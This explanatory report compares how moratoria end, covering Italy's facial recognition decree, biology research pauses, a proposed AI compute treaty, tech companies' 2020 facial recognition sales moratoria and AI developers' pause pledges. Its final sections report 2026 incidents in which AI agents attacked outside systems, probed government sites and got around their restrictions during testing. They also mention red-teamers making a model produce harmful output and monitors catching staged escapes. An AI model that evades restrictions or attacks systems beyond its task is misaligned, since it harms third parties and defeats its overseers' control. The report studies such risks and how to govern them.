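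The most disputed provision covers events with particular security needs, such as football matches. Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI, il rischio di una sorveglianza biometrica di massa* criticised the June draft for having the police store, for seven days, the names and face data of everyone who entered. The database would have included millions of people who had only gone to a match, a concert or a political rally. Studio Cataldi's *IA* (2026) reports that the final decree keeps the seven-day limit and still allows the police to link faces to ticket holders' details and search them after a crime.

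It is unclear how much of the suspension the decree has ended. Parliament had promised to keep the cameras suspended until a comprehensive law was in place, but the decree's facial recognition rules apply to the police. Supermarkets therefore probably have to wait until the end of 2027 to use them. It is harder to say whether the police still need the privacy authority's favourable opinion for uses the decree now permits. Parliament named nobody to declare the condition met, so a court may have to decide. Campaigners would also struggle to find out what the police are doing, because the authorities have repeatedly cited state secrecy when refusing Rete Diritti Umani Digitali's requests for information.

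### Two pauses in biology

Biologists started the best-known research pause themselves. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments, which join genes from different organisms. Some would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and others would have given them genes from animal viruses. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the altered organisms from spreading.

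About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if each laboratory matched its precautions to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should stay off limits. In June 1976, under its director Donald Fredrickson, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines for its grant holders.

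The biologists had little direct evidence of how dangerous the experiments were. They relied mainly on containment, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria meant to die outside them. Under the terms of Berg's letter, either adequate protection or better knowledge of the hazard could end the pause. Without the first option, the pause might have lasted many more years, since scientists could learn only so much about the dangers of organisms that nobody had made.

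Critics disputed both the decision to let recombinant DNA research resume and who had made it. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned that nobody could recall a new form of life after its release. In July 1976, two weeks after the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a panel of local residents, who questioned scientists on both sides for months. In early 1977 the panel recommended letting the research proceed with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. The panel reached a similar conclusion to the NIH, but other residents had more reason to trust it because its members' careers did not depend on the research.

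As the work continued without apparent harm, the NIH relaxed its guidelines several times. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to see the pause as a mistake. The lack of accidents is good evidence that the guidelines were strict enough, but it cannot show whether the experiments would have been as safe without them.

In October 2014 the US government suspended new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Accidents at federal laboratories that summer had raised concern about such work. The suspension initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10 of them. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy for deciding which experiments to fund, rather than until the experiments passed a test.

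A federal advisory board on biosecurity spent a year and a half on this question. It commissioned a risk and benefit assessment of more than 1,000 pages, and reported in May 2016 that only a small share of the research needed extra oversight. In January 2017 the White House published guidance on how departments should review such research, and said that adopting it would satisfy the requirements for lifting the moratorium. The health department adopted a review process on 19 December 2017, and the NIH, part of that department, resumed funding the same day.

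The government had therefore shown that it had a procedure for reviewing the experiments, but not that they were safe. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that such work had done almost nothing to prepare for pandemics and could start one by accident. Distrust grew when journalists at *Science* reported in 2019 that the government had approved two bird flu projects without announcing it. The review panel met in private. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous research of this kind until a stricter policy was ready.

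In both cases, the body that funded the research also made the final decision to restart it. This conflict of interest was smaller than a company's when it lifts its own pause, because the NIH did not sell the results, but it was large enough for outsiders to question the decision.

### Finke's exit terms for frontier AI

Herzog and Parson counted eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering and found most of them vague or incomplete. Proposals for AI treaties have similar gaps. Finke tries to fill them for an agreement between China and the NATO countries that would cap the compute used to train an AI model. The parties would raise the cap in steps, so they would not have to end the restriction in a single decision.

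The existing treaties he surveyed offer no model, so he proposes four criteria for a good condition:

- **Accuracy:** the condition holds only when the risk really has fallen, even if developers try to meet it cheaply or an opponent tries to keep the treaty going.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition holds.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about the risks has a plausible way out.
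- **Precedent:** states have used a similar condition successfully before.

He gives accuracy the most weight, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He then uses his own judgement to grade seven kinds of condition.

| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
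| No condition for relaxing the cap | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

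Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI. It is the only condition that gets a high grade for accuracy, but somebody has to decide how much progress is enough. One option is to pay testers to spend a fixed time trying to make a model produce harmful output. In one such exercise, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases in a combined 3,000 hours. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a pass mark for AI depended on who did the testing, it could therefore be as misleading as Virginia's 98 per cent.

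The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems too high. Finke himself doubts that a period without incidents under the cap would show that stronger models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. The recombinant DNA record was more informative because biologists were by then doing many of the experiments they had once suspended.

His recommendation combines several of these conditions:

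1. The cap stays in place for five years. During this time a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing it.
2. The conditions must address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
3. The parties have to agree to the conditions. If they cannot agree after five years, they may extend the treaty for two years or terminate it.
4. A state may withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

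The four-month notice period for withdrawal is meant to protect the parties from a country outside the treaty. If that country obtained enough chips to train a model at the cap, it would still need a data centre to run them, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A party that learned of the plan at the start could leave the treaty by the time the data centre was ready. Most comparable treaties require longer notice; in an earlier study of 86 international agreements, four months was at the 28th percentile.

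### How the recommendation compares

The table sets Finke's design beside the moratoria that governments and scientists have tried.

| How the moratorium ends | Example | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse by date | California, 2020–2023 | Nobody, unless the legislature renews it | The activity may resume |
| New law | Virginia, 2021–2022 | The legislature | The restriction continues |
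| New law or a date | Italy, since 2021 | Parliament, or the government under delegated powers | The suspension lapses on the date |
| Study by a named body | New York schools, 2020–2023 | The education commissioner, after the study | The suspension continues |
| Technical score | Virginia, since 2022 | State purchasing officials, using NIST's results | Products without a score stay forbidden |
| Expert consensus | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | Biologists at Asilomar, then the NIH | The pause lasts as long as scientists comply |
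| Later specification | US virus research, 2014–2017 | The White House and the health department | Funding stays suspended |
| Later specification, with a deadline | Finke's proposed AI treaty | The parties, on proposals from a new organisation | The treaty apparently ends |

The virus pause is the closest precedent for Finke's plan. The US government suspended the activity, then had an advisory board help set the terms for resuming it, and made the final decision itself. That took 38 months, so five years looks long enough for a new organisation to do similar work. But a single government controlled the money in the virus case, while Finke's organisation would have to satisfy China and 32 NATO members.

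Getting all 33 countries to agree would be hard. Suppose each has a 90 per cent chance of accepting the proposed conditions, independently of the others. The chance that all accept is 0.9^33, or about 3 per cent. If only the United States and China had to agree, it would be 0.9^2, or 81 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so the 3 per cent figure is probably too low, but a single determined country could still block the conditions. Finke suggests that the treaty could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough.

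If the parties to a five-year treaty accept neither the new conditions nor an extension, the treaty presumably expires. A country that wanted to resume training without restrictions could therefore reject every proposal, much as opponents of California's ban only had to stop its renewal. It could still claim to support safeguards in principle.

Under New York's default, the cap would stay until the parties accepted conditions for raising it, so blocking an agreement would only prolong the restriction. But a country that had fallen behind, or that opposed advanced AI altogether, could keep the cap in place after the danger had passed. The moratorium on commercial whaling has continued for decades partly because ending it takes a three-quarters majority.

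Finke reasonably worries that states may refuse to join a treaty they cannot leave, but his withdrawal clause already provides some protection. Under a continuing cap, a government that wanted to resume could give four months' notice and explain what extraordinary events justified its decision. Withdrawing would do it more diplomatic harm than letting a deadline pass, and the other parties would have time to respond. A continuing cap with this clause seems better than one that ends automatically after five years, provided governments don't treat every advance by a rival as an extraordinary event.

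The cap would also loosen in effect during the wait as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled each year, it would loosen by a factor of 243 over five years. By contrast, New York's schools could wait an extra year for a study without any camera becoming more powerful. An AI treaty would therefore need to give someone the authority to lower the cap long before the parties agreed on when to raise it.

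Finke does not say who would run the new organisation. Experts employed by AI developers would know the most about the models, but their employers would profit from an early restart. Experts who had campaigned for a permanent ban might never accept any evidence as sufficient. Cambridge had a panel of residents question scientists from both sides, which worked for a dispute over two universities' laboratories. The parties to an AI treaty could give a similar panel the right to examine the organisation's proposals in public before governments voted on them.

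## The 2020 corporate moratoria on selling facial recognition to police

A seller can also suspend a technology by refusing to supply it. In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, during an arrest, and protests against police violence and racism spread across the United States. Between 8 and 11 June, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on their sales of facial recognition. No law required these limits, so each company set its own terms and could later change them.

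### What each company promised

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress on 8 June that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". Bernoff's *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter. Krishna opposed the use of any company's software for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national dialogue on whether American police should use facial recognition. He gave no date or condition for IBM's return, so the company was leaving the market rather than declaring a moratorium. The Verge reported that IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology*. The letter covers only what IBM offers for sale, and "general purpose" leaves room for a system built for one customer.

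Two days later Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software for one year. The software is part of Rekognition, a cloud service that analyses images and video. Amazon's announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, exempts organisations such as Thorn, Marinus Analytics and the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which look for trafficking victims and missing children. Amazon hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", but it did not make the end of the suspension depend on those rules, so it could have let police use the software again in June 2021 even if Congress had done nothing. Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* that some advocacy groups called the announcement a "public relations stunt".

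Only Microsoft set a condition for lifting its moratorium. On 11 June its president, Brad Smith, said that the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was "a national law in place grounded in human rights". It had no such customers at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), so the promise affected only future sales. Three days earlier, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had complained that Microsoft had not ruled these out.

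| Part | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it withheld | General-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | Facial recognition in Rekognition | Facial recognition software |
| From whom | All customers | Police | US police departments |
| Stated exceptions | None | Groups looking for trafficking victims and missing children | None |
| Lifting condition | None | None beyond the period, one year | A national law "grounded in human rights" |
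| If Congress did nothing | IBM stays out | Police use may resume | The suspension continues |

In all three cases, the company itself had the authority to lift its moratorium. For Microsoft, this means deciding whether a law is sufficiently grounded in human rights. Microsoft already had an internal committee to decide which customers could buy the software, and it declined to publish the committee's criteria.

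Microsoft's condition also excluded state laws. In March 2020 Washington, its home state, had passed a law that required police to get a warrant before using facial recognition in investigations, except in emergencies, and required suppliers to allow tests of their products. Smith thought the law could be a model for the country, FedScoop reported. But under his promise Microsoft still could not sell to police in Washington, because the law was not national.

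### Amazon's moratorium since 2021

In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice", according to the Reuters report *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. The extension removed the end date but set no condition for lifting the moratorium. Amazon gave no explanation. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU said the threats from police use of the technology were "identical today" to those of a year before (ACLU (2021)). The ACLU wanted police to stop using it, whichever company supplied the software.

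The moratorium was still in force in May 2026, according to the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division. The terms describe it more narrowly than the 2020 announcement did. It covers only the use of Rekognition's face comparison feature by "police departments" in criminal investigations, and it allows searches for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found the reference to criminal investigations in an archived copy of the terms from 26 June 2020, 16 days after the announcement, so that limit dates from almost the start of the moratorium.

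The wording became important in January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. The Justice Department's summary described a tool to find images and videos containing nudity, weapons, explosives "and other identifying information". Rekognition can label a gun in a photograph without analysing faces, so the disclosure did not show that the FBI was matching faces. The FBI declined to comment to Computer Weekly. Amazon called it "false" to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium, but did not say whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies.

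The AWS terms suggest that it may not. One clause suspends the use of face comparison by "police departments", a phrase the clause does not define. Another sets rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations, and defines such an agency as a government body whose main work is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. Under these rules:

- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties.
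- The agency may not keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a court order, unless someone faces death or serious harm.
- It must tell the public how it uses facial recognition.

The second clause would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every law enforcement agency. The clause may predate June 2020, or Amazon may want it ready for when the moratorium ends. But on a literal reading, a city police force is barred from comparing a suspect's face with its database, while the FBI can do so if it follows the rules.

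A former Amazon employee, Charles Forrest, claimed in a British lawsuit that the company had sold Rekognition to UK law enforcement. Amazon's executives replied that they had kept the moratorium worldwide, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. Outsiders have little way to check whether this is true. In February 2026, a religious organisation that owned Amazon shares wanted the board to report any conflicts between the company's responsible AI policies and its sales, citing Amazon's business with the Department of Homeland Security and Israel's military. Amazon planned to stop shareholders from voting on the proposal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026).

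### Microsoft's new rules and IBM's British contract

Microsoft added restrictions while it waited for Congress. From June 2022, all new customers had to apply before they could use its facial recognition software, and existing customers had a year to get approval (*Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*). In May 2024, Microsoft barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI Service, which provides access to OpenAI's models, for facial recognition. An earlier version of the ban left out the words "for facial recognition purposes" and so appeared to bar police from the whole service. Microsoft told PYMNTS that this was a mistake (*Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*).

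Another rule from that month bars law enforcement worldwide from using the service with mobile cameras, including body and dashboard cameras, to identify people in real time in uncontrolled settings. Microsoft had already refused to let a Californian police department do this, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*.

In 2025 Microsoft still described its facial recognition services as "strictly prohibited for use by or for U.S. police departments". But its wording is inconsistent about federal agencies. Its *AI code of conduct* prohibits facial recognition by or for "a state or local police department", which would not include the FBI or immigration officers. Other rules in the code could still prohibit some federal uses, such as tracking a person continuously without consent.

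IBM returned to police facial recognition in Britain in 2023, when it won a £54.7 million Home Office contract for a system that would match fingerprints, and later faces, for immigration officers and the police. After The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported the contract, IBM replied that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. It also said the British system would compare photographs of suspects with a database and could not take in video, so nobody could use it to pick faces out of a crowd.

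IBM's defence is consistent with Krishna's letter, because a system built for the Home Office is not a general-purpose product and he had not promised to refuse all police work. It is harder to reconcile with press reports from 2020, which described the letter as a complete withdrawal from the technology. Unlike Microsoft, IBM never set a condition for selling such systems again, so it had none to meet when it did.

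### The law that Congress did not pass

In June 2020 a federal law seemed possible. House Democrats had just introduced a police reform bill, later named after George Floyd, that would have limited federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras. The House passed versions in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither. IBM wrote in support of the bill both times. In the second letter, Padilla (2021) gave four reasons for supporting it, all about holding the police accountable for misconduct, and did not mention facial recognition.

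The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act was a more direct response. Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues announced it on 25 June 2020. Their press release, reprinted by the surveillance-industry publication IPVM, cited the companies' promises. The bill would have prohibited federal use until Congress passed a law authorising particular uses. That law would have had to specify who could use the technology and for what purposes, set minimum accuracy rates, and protect privacy and due process.

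The bill failed to advance in 2020, and its sponsors introduced it again in June 2021 and March 2023 (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023)). It did not pass. Members of the current Congress have proposed at least three narrower measures:

- The Facial Recognition Act would regulate law enforcement's use of the technology. It went to committee in July 2025 and was still there in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025).
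- The Traveler Privacy Protection Act would limit facial recognition in airports. Three of its sponsors are Republicans, but it too was still in committee in September 2026 (LegiScan's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025)).
- The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, introduced in February 2026, would ban the two main immigration enforcement agencies from acquiring or using biometric identification. They would also have to delete the data they had collected (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026)).

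Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors must then start again.

The Facial Recognition Act is the most obvious candidate to satisfy Microsoft's condition because it covers police use throughout the country. A law about airports or immigration would leave most police forces without national rules. The Moratorium Act might also satisfy the condition, since its supporters could reasonably call it a national law grounded in human rights that governs the technology. Passing it might then free Microsoft to sell to the police just as Congress told federal agencies to stop buying. Microsoft presumably wanted a law that permits some police use under strict rules, but Smith's sentence does not require one.

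### Who supplied the police instead

The three companies had never been the main suppliers of facial recognition to American police. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams based on a search that used software from DataWorks Plus, a contractor that relied on algorithms from Rank One Computing and the Japanese company NEC. Another large supplier was the French company Idemia. Clearview AI, which sells searches of images copied from the internet, had told *The New York Times* that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its service in the previous year. None of these companies joined the moratoria.

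Police forces therefore had plenty of alternatives. FedScoop reported that about 150 companies had submitted algorithms to the US standards institute NIST for testing, and that Microsoft was the only one of them among the three companies that paused sales. In 2018 its software ranked first or second on most measures. Smith warned that if all responsible companies ceded the market to "those that are not prepared to take a stand", Black Americans in particular would be badly served (Bekker, 2020, *Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police*). He had a commercial reason to say so, but the risk is real, because a police force that can't buy a well-tested product may buy one that makes more mistakes. It may also buy a good one, such as NEC's, which has done well in tests too.

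In June 2021, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers had owned or used facial recognition. The survey covered the years up to March 2020, just before the moratoria. Fourteen of the agencies had used systems belonging to state governments, local police or companies, and 13 of those 14 did not track which systems their staff used. Without such records, an agency cannot tell whether its staff changed suppliers in June 2020.

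A second GAO report, in September 2023, covered seven law enforcement agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. Six of them ran about 63,000 searches through outside facial recognition services between October 2019 and March 2022, an average of 69 a day. The services included Clearview, as well as Thorn and Marinus Analytics, two of the organisations Amazon had exempted. Some federal investigators may therefore have kept using Rekognition indirectly, to look for victims of trafficking and child abuse, without anyone breaking Amazon's terms.

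The GAO figures show that federal agencies kept using the technology after the moratoria began. They don't show what would have happened without the moratoria, and they leave out city and county police, the customers Amazon and Microsoft mainly had in mind. The evidence on local police comes mostly from the companies that sell the technology. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches with its software, a figure the BBC could not confirm.

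Federal use has since expanded. The FBI listed 50 uses of AI in 2025, up from 19 the year before, and some involve facial recognition, according to Ground News' *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*. These figures count projects and don't measure how many searches each one involves.

Immigration enforcement provides the clearest recent example of an agency getting facial recognition from another company. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and compares it with government records. Illinois and Chicago claimed in a January 2026 lawsuit that federal officers had used it more than 100,000 times. The Department of Homeland Security disclosed that month that NEC was the supplier. Microsoft's 2024 rule on mobile cameras would probably have prevented an agency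 from building such an app with Microsoft's service, but the government was able to get one from another supplier.

### Sales by three companies and use by the police

The public evidence mostly supports the claim that Amazon and Microsoft kept their promises, if those promises are read narrowly. Nobody has shown that Amazon let a US police department compare faces in a criminal investigation after June 2020, or that Microsoft sold facial recognition to one. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, stopped using the feature. However, no independent auditor has checked either company's sales, so the lack of known violations doesn't prove that the companies complied.

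The evidence that the moratoria reduced police use of facial recognition is weak. Suppose 100 police forces use the technology, and 20 of them buy it from companies that then stop selling it to police. If 16 of the 20 switch to other suppliers and four give it up, the companies' police sales fall to zero, but the number of forces using facial recognition falls only to 96. If ten other forces adopt it over the next two years, the total rises to 106.

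The moratorium in this example had an effect despite that rise, because without it the total would have been 110. Similarly, the growth in police use since 2020 doesn't prove that the real moratoria had no effect. They probably had some, especially on small forces. Washington County had reportedly paid Amazon about $7 a month for its searches, and a force that could not afford a specialist supplier might have gone without facial recognition. Measuring the effect would require a list of Amazon's police customers in early 2020, which Amazon has not published, and a record of what each did next.

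The effect of a seller's moratorium on use depends on how easily customers can replace the product. A refusal by the only company with working software would stop the police as surely as a law, but when there are dozens of suppliers, a refusal mainly moves the business to companies with fewer scruples or less fear of bad publicity. Meyer and Murray (2020), in *U.S. tech firms are pausing facial recognition, but that creates a problem*, extended Smith's warning about rivals to China, where the government had made leadership in AI a national priority.

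The availability of substitutes also helps explain why Microsoft's condition remains unmet. American police could buy facial recognition elsewhere, so they had no reason to ask Congress for the law Microsoft required. The companies still selling to them had reason to be content with the delay, because they faced no federal rules and fewer large competitors. Virginia's restriction, by contrast, bound the police themselves, so local forces could not escape it by changing suppliers. Within a year, the legislature passed a law permitting some uses.

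Microsoft's suspension could therefore last indefinitely, even though Smith called for a law as soon as possible. The company probably loses little by keeping it, since it had no US police customers. If it ended the suspension without a law, it would be openly breaking a promise, and the embarrassment would grow with each year it had kept that promise. Amazon has no condition to wait for and could resume whenever it chose, but it would face similar criticism. Neither company has much reason to end its moratorium first, while the police can keep using facial recognition from NEC, Clearview and others under whatever state or local rules apply.

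## AI developers' own promises to pause

Amazon and Microsoft gave up little when they stopped selling facial recognition to the police, but an AI developer that stops training its best model holds back its main product while rivals carry on. The leading developers have nonetheless promised since 2023 to stop under certain conditions, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their work. Each company wrote its own conditions, judged whether it had met them and decided when to restart.

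### What the companies promised

Anthropic made the first detailed promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023. The company sorted AI models into safety levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set stronger safeguards for each level. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

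Sixteen companies made a broader promise at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to define thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below them. The promise is voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. If a company doesn't define a threshold in measurable terms, nobody can show that the company has crossed it.

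In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, graded the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by then. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and quotes the passage that supports each score. Its benchmark for halting is that a company should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can achieve the controls its own thresholds require.

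Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | What it covers | Median | With every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and measuring it | 17% | 39% |
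| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

Such a company would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median, so the companies could have promised much more without inventing anything new. On pausing, most of them used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and left it unclear who would make the final decision. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one briefly and then continuing to train.

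Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many of their thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them, so outsiders have little basis for checking whether the companies are keeping the Seoul promise. The frameworks also contained little definite detail about how the companies would keep control of their models, which mattered in 2026 because most of that year's pauses followed misbehaviour by AI agents.

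SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They graded what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company with a vague framework might be careful in practice, and one that makes a precise promise can later withdraw it.

A California law makes this somewhat riskier by allowing fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. But it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a company that has already rewritten a promise can hardly violate the old version. The maximum fine is also small for these companies, since Anthropic raised about 81,000 times as much when it sold shares in November.

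### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic replaced its safety policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on public plans for future safeguards and regular risk reports.

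The company gave competition as its reason, arguing that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates this reasoning with hypothetical numbers. In this example, advanced AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly but only 60 per cent if a rival does, so the chance falls by 20 percentage points if Anthropic stops alone and a rival takes its place. By this reasoning, Anthropic should ask everyone to slow down, but keep going if they refuse.

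The argument works only if Anthropic really is safer than its rivals, and each rival can believe the same about itself. Suppose each of three developers thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of developing AI safely and gives the other two 60 per cent. On this calculation, none has a reason to pause alone, even though all three would be better off with a joint pause that raised everyone's chances to 90 per cent.

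How often Anthropic would have to pause under the new policy also depends on what counts as a significant lead. In November Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would almost never have to pause if a significant lead means six months, but it might have to pause fairly often if six weeks is enough.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay by a software developer who has followed these promises since 2019, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down if every rival did too. The author calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. SaferAI's researchers had already warned that companies measuring their own risk against their competitors' can all lower their standards together.

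Anthropic's defenders could answer that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one the company would abandon under pressure. This is a fair point about Anthropic, but it also gives reason to trust other developers' absolute promises less, since Anthropic had the highest-rated framework and still withdrew the pledge when competition made it hard to keep.

The one absolute promise that remains is Anthropic's pledge to stop if it concludes that nobody can build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he would notice if this became true, or why he would then stop.

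### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic began suspending work in the summer of 2026, after their agents attacked outside computer systems during tests. The main sources for the August pauses are the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In every case, the developer itself decided to suspend the work.

| Who decided, and when | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Lifting condition |
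|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | An attack by its agents in July | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Unclear |
| Anthropic, July and August | Break-ins by its models during tests | External hacking tests, and the riskier training environments | Several weeks | Unclear |
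| OpenAI, September | Further misbehaviour by its agents | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | No end date given | OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Poor results in internal safety tests | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November | None; a precaution | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
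| Anthropic, November | A precaution against recursive self-improvement | Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days per model | None beyond the period |

A model acquires its basic abilities in pretraining, and reinforcement learning comes afterward. A developer can stop either stage and continue the other. Withholding a model from release stops neither, so OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and keep working on its successor.

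The pauses were real but mostly narrow. Anthropic kept releasing products throughout the autumn. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, on 9 November. At the end of that month, Amodei announced that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Tech Trenches, this pause covers some newer models and lasts until Anthropic improves the programs that detect misuse.

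Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June. In October, Amodei wrote that the delay had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. If he is right, the pause that set Anthropic back the most that year came just as it was dropping its written pledge to pause, so the wording of a policy is a poor guide to what a company will do.

### The September pause at OpenAI

OpenAI's pause in September was the broadest. The company had already stopped one training run in which an agent got around its restrictions. By 25 September it had extended the halt to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to "inference with tool-use" (letting a finished model act through other software). The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had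 additional safeguards in place.

OpenAI's promise is a conditional moratorium with a weak condition, because the company did not have to convince anyone else and "confident" has no measure. Suppose a new monitoring system catches 95 of 100 staged escapes. One executive might be confident with that result, while another might require 99. The public could not tell which standard the company had used, or whether it had lowered the standard because a rival was about to release a better model.

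Public statements don't make clear whether the pause has ended. Large-scale training had probably resumed by mid-November, or was about to. On 16 November OpenAI announced that METR, which tests AI models, would assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The safety cases and reviews that OpenAI had introduced by then may be the additional safeguards it had in mind, but the announcement doesn't connect them with the end of the pause.

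### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. No incident prompted the decision. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his condition for a longer delay: "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

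Anthropic used the time to change how it works. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving model capabilities to working on safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. The company was training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, to make the weights harder to steal, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws. Steps like these could justify a restart, but the figures measure effort, and a thief could still find a flaw that the company missed.

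Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. It would be half of a three-month lead. The net delay is probably shorter, because smaller-scale research continued in the meantime and will make up some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledges in a note to the essay.

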